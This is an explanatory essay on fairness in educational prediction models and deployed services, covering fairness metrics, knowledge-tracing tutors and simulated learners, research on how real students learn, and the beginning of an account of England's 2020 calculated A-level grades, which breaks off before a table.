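# Fairness in educational AI: testing the deployed service as well as the predictive model

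## What it means for a model, and for a service, to be fair

Schools, colleges and education agencies use predictive models to find students who need help, place them in courses, grade them and check their grants. A predictive model is a rule or a trained program that turns data about a student into a score or category, such as a 30% risk of dropping out. To study whether these models are fair, researchers usually compare the predictions with what later happened to the students, then check whether the mistakes fall more heavily on one group than another. The groups may be men and women, Black and white students, or pupils at urban and rural schools.

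Students encounter a model only as part of a deployed service, which also includes the threshold (the score at which the service acts on a student), the staff who read the scores, the help or sanction that follows, and any route for complaints. A good test result for the model doesn't show that the rest of the service is fair, so some people who build educational AI want fairness checks on both the model and the service.

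In *Experts' View on Challenges and Needs for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence* (Fenu, Galici and Marras, 2022), one respondent says fairness should be a property "of the offered service as well". The argument is that even when developers try to make a model's results fair, bias can still enter once a college uses the model with its own staff, rules and students. Another respondent drew a comparison with cloud-service contracts.

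The three researchers, at the University of Cagliari, emailed 2,175 authors from the 2021 proceedings of eight conferences on educational technology. Of these, 136 (about 6%) completed at least one section of the survey beyond the questions about themselves. Twenty-nine agreed to a follow-up, and the paper reports 28 half-hour interviews, which began in January 2022.

The survey is thin support for a general claim. Only 6% responded, and people who already worried about fairness may well have been more likely to answer. Fenu and colleagues don't report how many respondents held the view about services, attributing it to "several participants" and, a few lines later, to "a large segment". The respondents were mostly builders of educational AI, whom the paper describes as relatively new to thinking about fairness. The survey collected their opinions and did not check whether students did better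 under services tested at both levels. It shows that some builders hold the view, but the case for it has to come from elsewhere, beginning with what the usual tests measure.

### The tests, and why they collide

An early-warning system is a service that predicts which students may fail or drop out so that staff can step in. Its model flags some students for attention. The model's errors are missed students, who needed help but were not flagged, and wrongly flagged students, who did not need help. Papers often call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but which term applies to which error depends on whether the model predicts failure or success. The base rate is how common the outcome is in a group.

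Statistical parity holds when the model flags every group at the same rate, regardless of need. In symbols, with D = 1 for a flag and G for the group, P(D = 1 | G) must be the same for all groups. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, give the example of women who leave more courses in the first week because they enrolled in more to find the best fit. A dropout model that flagged men and women equally often would ignore a real difference.

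Equalized odds takes into account whether students need help. Let Y = 1 for a student who needs help, D = 1 for a student who is flagged, and G be the student's group. Equalized odds requires P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G) and P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G) each to be the same across groups, so that every group has the same rate of missed students and the same rate of wrongly flagged ones. Equal opportunity is a weaker test that requires only one of the two rates to match. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023) sets out a version that, applied to an early-warning system, requires the rate of missed students to match.

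A model is calibrated if its risk scores match outcomes in every group, so that about 30% of the students with a 30% risk score have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Where the model gives only a yes or a no, researchers use a coarser test, which requires that the same share of flagged students in each group turn out to need help. Kizilcec and Lee show how little this coarser test can guarantee. Suppose 25% of men and 50% of women will drop out. A model could flag every man and only a handful of women, chosen so that 25% of them will drop out too. It would pass the test, but nearly all the women at risk would miss out on the help that every man receives.

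A good model can meet all the fairness criteria at once if the groups have equal base rates, but generally can't if the rates differ. Suppose 200 of 1,000 students in one group need help and 400 of 1,000 in another. A model that catches 80% of the students in need and wrongly flags 10% of the others in each group satisfies equalized odds. But it flags 160 + 80 = 240 students in the first group and 320 + 60 = 380 in the second, so statistical parity fails. The flag is also less reliable in the first group, where two thirds of flagged students need help, against 84% in the second. Cutting the number of wrongly flagged students in the first group from 80 to 30 would fix this, because 160 of 190 flagged students, or 84%, would then need help. But the first group's rate of wrongly flagged students would fall to 3.75% while the second group's stayed at 10%, so the model would no longer satisfy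 equalized odds.

If a share *p* of students need help (the base rate), and a model catches a share *c* of them and wrongly flags a share *w* of the rest, then the share of flagged students who need help is *cp* / (*cp* + *w*(1 − *p*)). When *c* and *w* are equal across groups, this share still rises with *p*, unless *w* is zero. So two groups can have both equal error rates and the same share of flagged students who need help only if their base rates match or the model never wrongly flags anyone. A calibrated score has a similar problem. Its average in each group must equal that group's base rate, so the group with more need gets higher scores on average, and a single threshold will usually catch a larger share of its students in need and wrongly flag a larger share of the others.

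Kizilcec and Lee trace the formal results to Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) and Chouldechova (2017), and they cite later demonstrations on automated scoring of English tests and on predictions of which university students are at risk. They also relay a caution that unequal error rates can result from how risk is spread within each group, without any defect in the model. In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021) conclude from the same mathematics that picking a test is a social and political choice.

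Someone has to choose a fairness test for the model, and the choice depends on what the service does when the model flags a student. A service might use a dropout score to assign a student a personal tutor or to put the student on academic probation. Kizilcec and Lee lean towards statistical parity where the action harms the student, and towards tests that take account of need where the service offers study support.

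### From data to appeal

For every service, someone has to decide what the records stand for. A college that wants to predict "success" may use grade average as its measure, but Kizilcec and Lee point out that grades also reflect unequal resources and graders' biases. The inputs have the same problem, since a model that gives credit for advanced high-school courses counts against students whose schools never offered any. Porayska-Pomsta, Holmes and Nemorin (2024), in *The Ethics of AI in Education*, add the case of a school district that marks more strictly than its neighbour. Equalized odds and calibration can't detect bias in the recorded outcome, because both treat that outcome as the truth when they compare it with the prediction. A model that reproduces biased grades exactly will therefore pass both tests.

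Training usually aims at overall accuracy, which a model can achieve by fitting the majority well even if it fits other groups less well. Holstein and Doroudi (2021), in *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education*, give the example of a mostly white college, where the model may learn to distinguish among white students more finely than among Black and Native American students. Removing group labels from the data does little to fix this. They cite models predicting dropout from online courses that were never given students' gender but still differed in accuracy between men and women. Testing the model is a good way to find such gaps. *Inside the Black Box* (2023) reports that predictions of college success were less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. It also compares four correction techniques and finds that those that build fairness into the training generally worked better than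 those that adjust the data beforehand.

Someone has to set a threshold before a college can act on a model's scores. A college with few advisers may set it high and accept that it will miss more students who need help. To reach equalized odds, it will typically need a different threshold for each group, so two students with the same score can be treated differently because of their group. Kizilcec and Lee note that this conflicts with the principle that similar individuals deserve similar treatment. Changing the thresholds also shifts errors from one group to another and, as *Fairness Theatre* (2026) puts it, changes which students a college can see well enough to help.

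*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) uses an example from the criminal courts to show what can happen when a person acts on a model's score. Judges receive a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The maker of the scoring tool may promise that racial disparity in treatment will stay below some figure if the court uses certain thresholds. But judges follow the recommendations inconsistently. A judge who accepts only some of them has in effect shifted the threshold, so the promised figure no longer applies. If the judge departs from the score more often for one kind of defendant, the promise may be meaningless.

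Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the framing trap, in which the tester leaves out part of the system that is supposed to be fair. Computer scientists fall into it easily because they learn to describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore the rest, which is normally a good habit. With fairness, the part they ignore contains the decision that affects the person. For a defendant, that decision is release, bail or detention, and the score is one input to it. Testing a model on old records, apart from its setting, also fails to show whether the result will hold elsewhere, even in another court in the same country, or how the tool will change the behavior of the people around it. Judges may defer to a number because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a company produced it.

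Their argument is conceptual and its main example comes from courts, but it applies readily to schools. Holstein and Doroudi imagine two displays for teachers, both running on the same model of student learning. One leads teachers to question their beliefs about a student's ability, which may push them towards fairer habits. The other mostly makes teachers feel that their beliefs are confirmed, even when they are wrong, which may entrench unfair habits. A test of the model would give the same result for both displays. Kizilcec and Lee describe a similar hazard, in which an admissions officer distrusts the model only when a prediction contradicts a stereotype.

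After the decision, the student receives help or a sanction. Being flagged can itself harm students, because instructors may expect less of them and act in ways that lower their performance, which psychologists call the Pygmalion effect. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) warns that a risk label can lead staff to offer less support and so bring about the predicted failure, and it recommends measuring whether being flagged helps or harms. The help may also fail, because a model that predicts who will struggle has learned correlations, which may not show what would help. Kizilcec and Lee cite a very large field experiment in online higher education that used machine learning to match students with behavioral interventions. Even the best models did no better than giving everyone the same intervention or assigning interventions at random.

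The last stage, appeal, gets the least attention. Kizilcec and Lee define fairness as the absence of bias and explicitly leave out due process. They accept the odd consequence that a college admitting students by random number would be arbitrary but unbiased. Selbst and colleagues object to such narrowing. They write that law is mostly about procedure, since an employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law but may not break it by firing the same person for another reason, although the outcome is identical. In the Cagliari survey, one respondent wanted more accountability for a decision that a student must repeat a course than for a small recommendation on a learning platform. An appeals process can also add a disparity, because it corrects mistakes only for students who know about it and have time to use it, and those students may not be spread evenly across groups.

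### One fair model, two unequal results

In an invented example of the gap between the levels, groups A and B each have 1,000 students, 200 of whom need help. In each group, the model flags 160 of the students who need help and 80 of those who don't. It misses 20% of the students in need and wrongly flags 10% of the rest in both groups, so equalized odds holds. Because the base rates are equal, statistical parity also holds, and flagged students are equally likely to need help in both groups. The model passes every yes-or-no test described above.

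Advisers then try to contact the flagged students. They reach 90% in group A and 60% in group B, and within each group the rate is the same for students who need help and students who don't. The help works for half of the students they reach who need it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who need help | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged, and need help | 160 | 160 |
| Reached by an adviser, and need help | 144 | 96 |
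| Helped | 72 | 48 |

The service helps 36% of the students who need it in group A and 24% in group B. All of the difference arises after the model makes its predictions.

The same tests can find the gap if the tester applies them to a later stage. Scantamburlo and colleagues observe that researchers apply the same formulas sometimes to predictions and sometimes to decisions, often without specifying which. If D stands for "an adviser reached the student" instead of "the model flagged the student", the formula for equalized odds stays the same, but the service fails the test badly because it misses 28% of the students in need in group A and 52% in group B.

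Numbers like these show where the problem is, but not what causes it. Perhaps the college's advisers call during the day and more students in group B have jobs, or perhaps advisers give up sooner on group B. These causes need different remedies, so someone would have to investigate why the gap occurs.

The disparity can also feed back into the model. Suppose the same students return the next term with nothing else changed. In group A, 128 still need help, and in group B, 152 do, so the base rates are now 12.8% and 15.2%. The service has created a difference between two groups that started out identical, and the fairness tests now conflict for them.

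A service can also help two groups equally even when its model treats them unequally. Suppose the model catches 160 of the 200 students in need in group A and 120 of the 200 in group B. It fails equal opportunity because it misses 20% of one group and 40% of the other. If advisers then reach 60% of flagged students in group A and 80% in group B, they reach 96 students in need in each group and help 48 in each. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove mathematical versions of both cases: classifiers that are fair in isolation may not form a fair system, and parts that look unfair can combine into a fair one. In the second case, however, the equality lasts only as long as advisers keep up their extra effort for group B, and they still don't see the 80 students there whom the model missed.

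### How far out to test

Researchers disagree about how much of this a fairness assessment has to cover. The narrowest answer is that tests of the model are the workable standard. In a 2023 chapter for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee define algorithmic bias as a systematic difference in a model's performance between groups. Whether such a difference harms anyone depends on how people use the results. The definition therefore separates bias, which an analyst can measure from predictions and outcomes, from harm, which takes much more evidence to establish.

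Kizilcec and Lee give the best case for testing only the model, though they go further themselves. Model evaluation already has standard methods, such as the table of correct and incorrect predictions, and a fairness measure can reuse them. To measure bias in the data or in the action, an analyst needs to know much more about the setting, such as which population the data should represent or whether a flag discourages the student who receives it. A company that sells to hundreds of colleges won't know that for each of them. *Don't Forget the Teachers* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2025) reports interviews with staff at six providers of educational software built on large language models (programs that generate text) and with 23 educators. The providers concentrated on faults visible in the software's output, such as biased or false text, which suggests that companies do work this way. Educators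 felt best equipped to deal with those same faults and worried more about effects that appear only in use, such as weaker learning and heavier workloads. The samples are small and unrepresentative, as the researchers acknowledge, but the mismatch would make sense if each group attends to what it can observe.

It is reasonable to run the model tests first because they are feasible, but passing them does not show that the service is fair. In the example above, a college would pass the model test even though it helps 50% more students in one group than in the other.

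Kizilcec and Lee hold that both the model and the service need assessment. They divide an algorithmic system into measurement, model learning and action, and recommend testing for discrimination at each step so that whoever runs the system can fix a fault where it arises. Holstein and Doroudi reach a similar view starting from teachers and classrooms. Scantamburlo and colleagues go further, maintaining that only a decision can cause unfairness, not a prediction model as such, because only a decision changes anyone's life. They still hold the people who make the model responsible for giving the decision-maker a sound prediction and the information needed to use it fairly, while the decision-maker is responsible for what follows. Their position therefore stops short of making the service the only thing worth testing, which their claim about decisions would imply if read literally.

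Even if the service result is what counts, testing the model as well lets a college work out what to fix. If the college knows only that it helped 72 students in one group and 48 in the other, it cannot tell whether to retrain the model or change how its advisers work.

The whole setting is too large to test, as Selbst and colleagues admit. They advise drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social one, such as the model and the adviser who reads its predictions, and stating where the boundary lies so that nobody misunderstands what the fairness guarantee covers. Fairness also has competing definitions for a service, as it does for a model. If a tutoring program raises results equally for richer and poorer students, the old gap between them remains. Kizilcec and Lee call this equality, and reserve equity for a program that helps the weaker group more and so narrows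 the gap. Most of the educational technology studies they cite found widening gaps, which meet neither definition.

Madaio and colleagues argue that fairness in the model or the service is not enough while schooling itself is unjust. They criticize the habit of checking whether a model performs equally well for every group, because they hold that a system can reproduce injustice whatever the result. Engineers could make software that watches students during remote exams equally accurate across groups, for example, but it would still rely on someone's idea of normal behavior, which a disabled student or a student minding a child may not fit. Educational researchers in the 1960s described minority pupils as "culturally deprived" and as potential dropouts, and Madaio and colleagues see the same stigma in the risk labels that early-warning systems assign today. The data used to train these systems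 record the results of unequal schooling. They add that it is often unclear how a prediction is supposed to keep a student enrolled. In their view, fairness researchers have mostly failed to ask whether such models should exist at all.

They single out Kizilcec and Lee for assuming that "the innovation is beneficial in general", so that only the distribution of benefits remains to be settled. This reading is somewhat unfair, because the phrase introduces a set of stylised graphs about achievement gaps, and the same chapter warns that algorithmic systems can cause harm. The wider criticism still holds, because it applies to the tests themselves. Equalized odds compares students who have the same recorded outcome. If one group has twice the base rate of another because its schools had less money, the test takes that difference as given and measures only whether the model handles it evenly.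 Statistical parity does not take the difference as given, but it does not assess the schools either.

*When fairness is an abstraction* (2024), a study of 12 Swedish policy and industry documents about AI in compulsory schooling, treats fairness as a property of social, political and economic systems and denies that an AI system can be fair on its own. A well-designed system used by an unjust authority or company can still make matters worse. This view of fairness covers more than the deployed service, since even a college that equalized the work of its advisers could not equalize the schools its students came from.

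The structural critics do not offer a standard that a particular college could meet or miss. Madaio and colleagues would probably reply that this is deliberate, because a passing grade lets an unjust arrangement continue. They propose instead that people from the affected groups should help frame a project from the start and should be able to stop it if nobody can make it equitable. They accept that finding performance gaps between groups "may be a good start", so they do not object to testing the model or the service, but they disagree with the other researchers about what a pass allows anyone to conclude. In the two-group example, a college could raise its advisers' contact rate in group B to 90% and help 72 students in each group. Madaio and colleagues would still ask why 400 students needed help and who decided to use a risk score to find them.

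## Adaptive tutors that decide when a student has practised enough

An adaptive tutor, or intelligent tutoring system, is a program that sets exercises, usually in mathematics, and uses a student's answers to choose what comes next. Many of these programs also end practice on a skill once their model estimates that the student has mastered it. The program acts on this estimate directly, without human advisers like those in the college example above, and the help it gives is practice. A student whose practice ends too early leaves without the skill and counts as a missed student, while one whose practice ends too late wastes time on something already learned.

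### How a tutor estimates mastery

The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. Nobody can observe which, so the only evidence is a string of right and wrong answers. Four probabilities connect the answers to the hidden knowledge:

- *L*₀ is the chance that the student already knows the skill before the first question.
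- *T* is the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill learns it at any given question.
- *S* is the chance of a slip, a wrong answer from a student who knows the skill.
- *G* is the chance of a lucky guess, a right answer from a student who doesn't.

Let *L* be the estimated probability that the student knows the skill. After each answer, the program uses Bayes' rule to update *L*, based on how likely that answer is from a student who knows the skill and from one who doesn't. After a right answer, *L* becomes *L*(1 − *S*) / [*L*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *L*)*G*]. After a wrong answer, it becomes *LS* / [*LS* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *G*)]. The student may also have learned the skill from the question, so the program then increases the updated *L* by (1 − *L*)*T*. Practice ends when *L* passes a threshold, typically 0.95.

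In one example, the program starts with *L*₀ = 0.07, *T* = 0.10 and *S* = *G* = 0.20 for a student. With these slip and guess rates, a right answer multiplies the odds that the student knows the skill by four, and a wrong answer divides them by four. The student gets the first question wrong and the next four right.

| Answer | Estimate before | After Bayes' rule | After allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
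| 1, wrong | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| 2, right | 12% | 35% | 41% |
| 3, right | 41% | 74% | 76% |
| 4, right | 76% | 93% | 94% |
| 5, right | 94% | 98% | 98% |

The tutor moves the student on after the fifth answer. If that answer had been wrong, the estimate would have dropped to 80%, and the student would have needed two more right answers to finish.

Developers normally estimate the four probabilities from the records of earlier students, and the tutor's estimate depends heavily on them. If *L*₀ is zero and *T* is 0.05, the first four answers in the table give an estimate of 84%. With *T* at 0.30, the same answers give 99%, and practice is already over. An accurate estimate therefore depends on how fast the particular student learns, but the tutor usually applies one set of probabilities to everyone.

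### Slow and fast learners in simulation

In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) used simulated students to study how this affects slower learners. In a simulation, the researcher knows whether each student has really learned the skill. They called an outcome equitable if different groups of students end up with the same knowledge, even if some take longer, and acknowledged that this definition was a value judgment.

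Doroudi and Brunskill simulated slow learners, who had a 5% chance of learning the skill at each question, and fast learners, who had a 30% chance. On average, a slow learner needs 20 questions and a fast learner about three. Both kinds started without the skill, and both had a 20% chance of slipping when they knew it and of guessing correctly when they didn't. Doroudi and Brunskill fitted one shared model to 200 students, split evenly between the two kinds, and got an intermediate learning rate of 9.6%. They then tested a tutor using that model on 5,000 students of each kind, and compared it with a tutor that used the true model for each kind and with simple rules that end practice after several right answers in a row.

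| What ends practice | Slow learners left without the skill | Fast learners left without the skill | Unneeded questions, slow | Unneeded questions, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, 95% threshold | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| True model for each kind, 95% threshold | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

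(Unneeded questions are averages for the students who learned the skill.)

The shared model overestimates how fast slow learners learn, so it lets too many of them stop practising too early. The three-in-a-row rule contains no explicit model, but it treats all students alike and does worse than the shared model. Requiring five correct answers in a row nearly removes the gap, but adds about ten unneeded questions per student.

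Equal practice for everyone is much less fair than any of these. After *n* questions, a fraction 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> of slow learners still lack the skill, so giving everyone twenty questions would leave 36% of slow learners without it but almost no fast learners. Doroudi and Brunskill calculated that equal practice could match the shared model's small gap only by giving students about 46 unneeded questions on average. The tutor does better because even a poorly fitting model responds to wrong answers. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022) reran the setup in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*. The shared model gave slow learners 23.5 questions on average and fast learners 8.3. The fast learners' model stopped slow learners after about 14 questions, when 39% still lacked the skill.

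In a second set of simulations, Doroudi and Brunskill used students who improved gradually, a mismatch with knowledge tracing, which cannot represent a half-learned skill. A student's chance of answering question *i* correctly was 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + γ*i*)), where θ is starting ability, on average −2, and γ is the learning rate, 0.05 for slow learners and 0.10 for fast ones. Fitted to these students, the knowledge tracing model produced slip rates above 40%, so a student who got half the answers right looked like one who knew the skill but often slipped.

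The tutor therefore ended practice far too early for everyone. When it stopped, slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next question right, and fast learners had a 60% chance. Fitting a separate model to each kind of student had nearly closed the gap in the first simulations, but here the gap was still 11 points (45% and 56%). Stopping after three correct answers in a row gave almost the same result, and stopping after five gave 67% and 76%.

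Doroudi and Brunskill made the comparison with equal practice only for the first set, but their formula can be used to make it here too. For students of average starting ability, 40 questions each would bring slow learners to 50% and fast learners to 88%, a much wider gap than the tutor's. Ten questions each would give a gap of only 9 points, but neither group would have made much progress (18% and 27%), so the size of the gap means little without the level that students reach.

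The remedy in both papers is to estimate each student's learning rate during practice. Doroudi and Brunskill fitted the gradual-learning formula to each student's answers as they came in, and both kinds of gradual learner then reached about 96%. When they used this method on the all-or-nothing learners from the first simulations, almost all of them learned the skill, but slow learners got 19 unneeded questions on average. Tschiatschek and colleagues kept knowledge tracing but did not assume at the start whether a student was slow or fast. Over 20 skills, both groups learned 97% of the material, the slow learners in 493 questions and the fast learners in 120. With a single skill, the method did no better than the shared model, because a few answers are little evidence of how fast someone learns.

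### Equal accuracy, unequal learning

A developer checking a tutor for fairness would probably start by measuring how well the model predicts each group's next answers. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Tschiatschek and colleagues simulated a case in which comparing AUC between groups gives the wrong answer about whether a tutor is fair. Their two groups of simulated students differed in how fast they learned and how often they guessed right. Each group's true model had a different AUC, 0.739 for the first group and 0.671 for the second, which looks unfair to the second. Yet when the tutor used those models, both groups learned 96% of the 20 skills. The researchers then chose a single model with almost the same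 AUC for both groups, 0.672 and 0.673. When the tutor used that model, the first group learned 29% of the skills and the second learned 75%.

This can happen because the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, while the stopping rule depends on the mastery estimate itself. The single model assumed a 65% chance of learning at every question. Starting from zero, its estimate can pass 95% after two questions if the student gets the second one right. Both groups got about three questions per skill, far too few for the first group, whose members learned slowly and guessed right 40% of the time. The researchers picked this model to make the point, so the result shows that an accuracy check won't catch the problem, but not how often real tutors have it.

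Most fairness audits of these models check accuracy. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, cite one audit that found classic knowledge tracing about equally accurate across demographic groups, and another that found a small overall gap but large gaps on single skills. They tested four newer models, all neural networks, on 15.9 million mathematics answers from the Eedi platform. All four predicted less well for pupils whose families qualified for free school meals or similar support, a common British marker of poverty. The AUC was about two points lower for these pupils, and the most accurate model had the widest gap. Two standard corrections applied during training made no useful difference. In a second dataset, from the Open University, accuracy did not differ by poverty, but the models predicted women's results less well than men's. These measurements don't show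 whether the poorer pupils learned less, which would require testing the pupils.

### What happens with real students

Simulated students don't get bored, click through the hints or have a teacher nearby. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated only one skill at a time, and they call for trials with real learners. Some classroom evidence supports their findings. They report that Corbett and Anderson originally saw weaker students get less practice than they needed. Corbett and Anderson then adjusted the model's probabilities to each student's error rate, but in later experiments the weaker students still tended to score lower on the final test, although the model had predicted mastery for nearly all of them.

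A bigger doubt is whether real students differ in learning speed the way the simulated ones do. Koedinger and colleagues (2023) analyzed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students and found that students differ a lot in where they start but hardly at all in how fast they improve. A student at the 25th percentile for starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80% accuracy, and one at the 75th needed about 4. When students were ranked by learning rate instead, the figures were about 8 and 7. Doroudi and Brunskill assumed the reverse in their simulation, where the two groups started with the same knowledge and differed only in how fast they learned.

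Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, refitted the same model to 26 of the 27 datasets and showed that the finding depends on which attempts the analysis includes. In the 20 datasets where the comparison was possible, they kept only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. The estimated spread in starting knowledge barely changed, but the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%. One likely reason is that tutors with a mastery rule end practice early for quick learners, so the length of a student's record depends on how well the student was doing.

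*Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026), a company study of 7,161 users of a test-preparation app, avoids part of that problem because the app hardly uses performance to pick questions. The study again found little variation in learning rates. But users could quit whenever they liked, and the researchers dropped any skill with fewer than five attempts, which may have removed many of the people who struggled. The simulated sixfold difference in speed is probably too large, but it is still unclear by how much.

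Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested the three-in-a-row rule directly in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, randomly assigning more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, to different versions of a mathematics program. Some had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, and others could move on when they chose. Among students without the program's AI helper, the rule raised the share who reached three in a row by 28.7 percentage points but made no detectable difference to test scores a week later. The practice lasted one class period and the test had only two questions on the practiced topic, so a small benefit could have gone undetected. Still, a school that compared groups by how many students "mastered" a skill would be using a measure that can rise a lot without any visible gain in learning.

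The stopping rule often hardly matters because students don't practice enough to reach it. LA School Report described a 2026 Stanford study in which students used an AI tutoring program for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy's AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools and likewise concluded that the main obstacle was engagement rather than access.

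Students at better-off schools seem to use these programs more. Hannan and Eynon (2025), in *Widening the Digital Divide*, studied 66,451 Australian high-school students who used a tutor called AdaptiveMath in 2023. Their estimates imply that students at a school on the 75th percentile of social advantage completed about 12 more modules in the year than students at a school on the 25th. The average was 58. Students in remote areas mastered 22 modules on average, compared with almost 40 in major cities. Hannan and Eynon measured achievement with the platform's own score, which the platform calculates from modules mastered. Their finding that the number of modules mastered accounts for more than half of the link between a school's advantage and its students' achievement is therefore partly a result of how the score is calculated.

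A follow-up, *Who Benefits from Intelligent Tutoring Systems?* (Hannan, 2026), added national test scores for some of 17,633 students who used the tutor in 2024. Hannan concludes that a school's collective use of the tutor helps only above a certain level of advantage, but the results don't support this well. Each extra module mastered was associated with 0.74 more points on the national test in the least advantaged quarter of schools and 0.78 in the most advantaged quarter, and the first figure is based on only 619 students. In the group with national scores, advantaged schools also no longer showed clearly higher use. Both studies are correlational, so they can't separate the tutor's effect from other differences between schools.

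Results from controlled studies are more encouraging. In *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?*, Leite, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined 18 American studies of 11 tutors and found an average gain of 0.27 standard deviations. Low achievers gained about as much as other students, though gains were smaller in studies that included rural schools.

Which students benefit may also depend on the teacher. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* cites evidence that human help alongside an AI tutor benefits lower-performing students more than others. But teachers can't help everyone in a lesson. Qiao Jin of NC State and colleagues studied 339 students in 14 classes that used a mathematics tutor called MATHia, and found that teachers tended to help the same students repeatedly (AlphaGalileo, *Teachers Tend to Help the Same Kids Repeatedly*, 2026).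 Even if the stopping rule is fair, some struggling students could still go without the help that others get.

### When fair parts make an unfair whole

Small differences on each skill can add up over a course. In the first simulation, the shared model left 5.5% of slow learners and 0.3% of fast learners without the skill. If a course had 20 such skills and the failures were independent, only 32% of slow learners would learn all of them, compared with 94% of fast learners. The real difference could be larger, because later skills often build on earlier ones.

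Groups can also end up with different results when no single step favors either of them. Suppose a school admits students to an advanced course only if they pass both the tutor's mastery check and a written quiz. Each screen passes 80% of group A and 80% of group B, so each satisfies statistical parity. In group A, both screens reject the same students, so 80% pass both. In group B, the rejections are independent, so 64% (0.8 × 0.8) pass both. Because the share passing both screens can be anything from 60% to 80% when each passes 80%, the school has to match the results student by student to find the actual share.

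Dwork and Ilvento's proofs that fair parts can form an unfair system mostly use individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision have similar chances of a good outcome. Their first theorem covers tasks that compete for the same people. For any two such tasks, apart from trivial cases, some selection methods are fair when used alone but become unfair when each person can be chosen for only one task, whatever rule settles the conflicts.

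Two students who are equally suited to a mathematics club might each have an 80% chance of selection when considered for it. The club meets at the same time as reading support, which takes priority. Because their reading differs, one student has a 50% chance of being sent to reading support and the other has a 10% chance. Their chances of joining the club are therefore 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% and 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. To prevent this unfairness, Dwork and Ilvento propose randomly choosing one task to consider each person for, then applying only that task's selection method. This preserves fairness but selects fewer people overall.

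Their second theorem covers repeated chances at the same thing, such as applications to several colleges. Even if every college is fair and every student applies to all of them, the chance of getting in somewhere can be unfair. They show a related problem for groups. In one group, everyone has a 75% chance of acceptance, while in the other, half are certain to get in and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If everyone gets two tries, 94% of the first group get in at least once, compared with 88% of the second.

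If people must instead pass both times, the first group's rate falls to 56% and the second group's to 63%, so the advantage shifts to the second group although the screens haven't changed. A tutor's developer could test the mastery check thoroughly and still not know which group the school's rules would favor.

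## England's calculated exam grades of 2020

A levels are England's main school-leaving exams. Most students take three subjects at 18, and universities choose applicants largely by their grades, which run from A* down to E, with U for ungraded. On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. It directed Ofqual, the exam regulator, to replace them with calculated grades that followed roughly the same distribution as in earlier years. About 275,000 students were waiting for 718,000 A-level grades.

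Ofqual designed both the model and the rules for when to use it. It also published the formulas and its own fairness tests, so readers can trace how a gap between schools arose.

### From a school's past results to a student's grade

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. For every student in every subject, schools submitted the grade the student would most likely have got and the student's rank among everyone the school had entered for that subject and given the same grade. Ofqual trusted the rankings more than the grades. Research had found that teachers' estimates correlate well with exam results, at 0.76 to 0.85, but that about a third are too high and only a sixth too low. In 2020 teachers gave an A or A* to 37.7% of entries, compared with 25.2% in the 2019 exams.

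The model predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject, then gave them out by rank. For each grade it calculated the share of the class that should get that grade or better:

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

- *c* is the share of the school's students who reached that grade over the previous three years.
- *q* is the share that national figures predict for this year's class, based on its results in GCSEs, the exams students take at 16.
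- *p* is the same prediction for the school's past students.
- *r* is the share of students with GCSE records, in this year's class or the past ones, whichever is lower.

In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of a school's 89 past students had got a B or better. The 2020 class of 35 had better GCSE results than the past students, so the national figures predicted that 43.7% of the class would get a B or better, compared with 38.3% of the past students. GCSE records existed for 89% of the class. The model therefore gave 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5% of the class a B or better, which came to 17 students. The student ranked 17th got a B and the 18th got a C, whatever grades their teachers had given them. The last-ranked student got a U, largely because 4 of the 89 past students had.

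A final step compared each subject's results with a national prediction and shifted the grade boundaries so that the results matched it. The students closest to a boundary were the first to change grade.

### The rule for small classes

The results of a few past students are a poor guide to the results of the next few, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of students in the 2020 class, *n*, and the number of the school's past entries, *m*, which is *H* = 2*nm* / (*n* + *m*). Ofqual used only the teachers' grades if *H* was below 5 and only the model's grades if it was above 15. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − *H*) / 10 and the model's grades had the rest.

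The table compares what happens to a student whose teachers expect an A in a class of 4 and in a class of 30. The schools have equally good past results and no change in GCSE results. The table leaves out the national adjustment.

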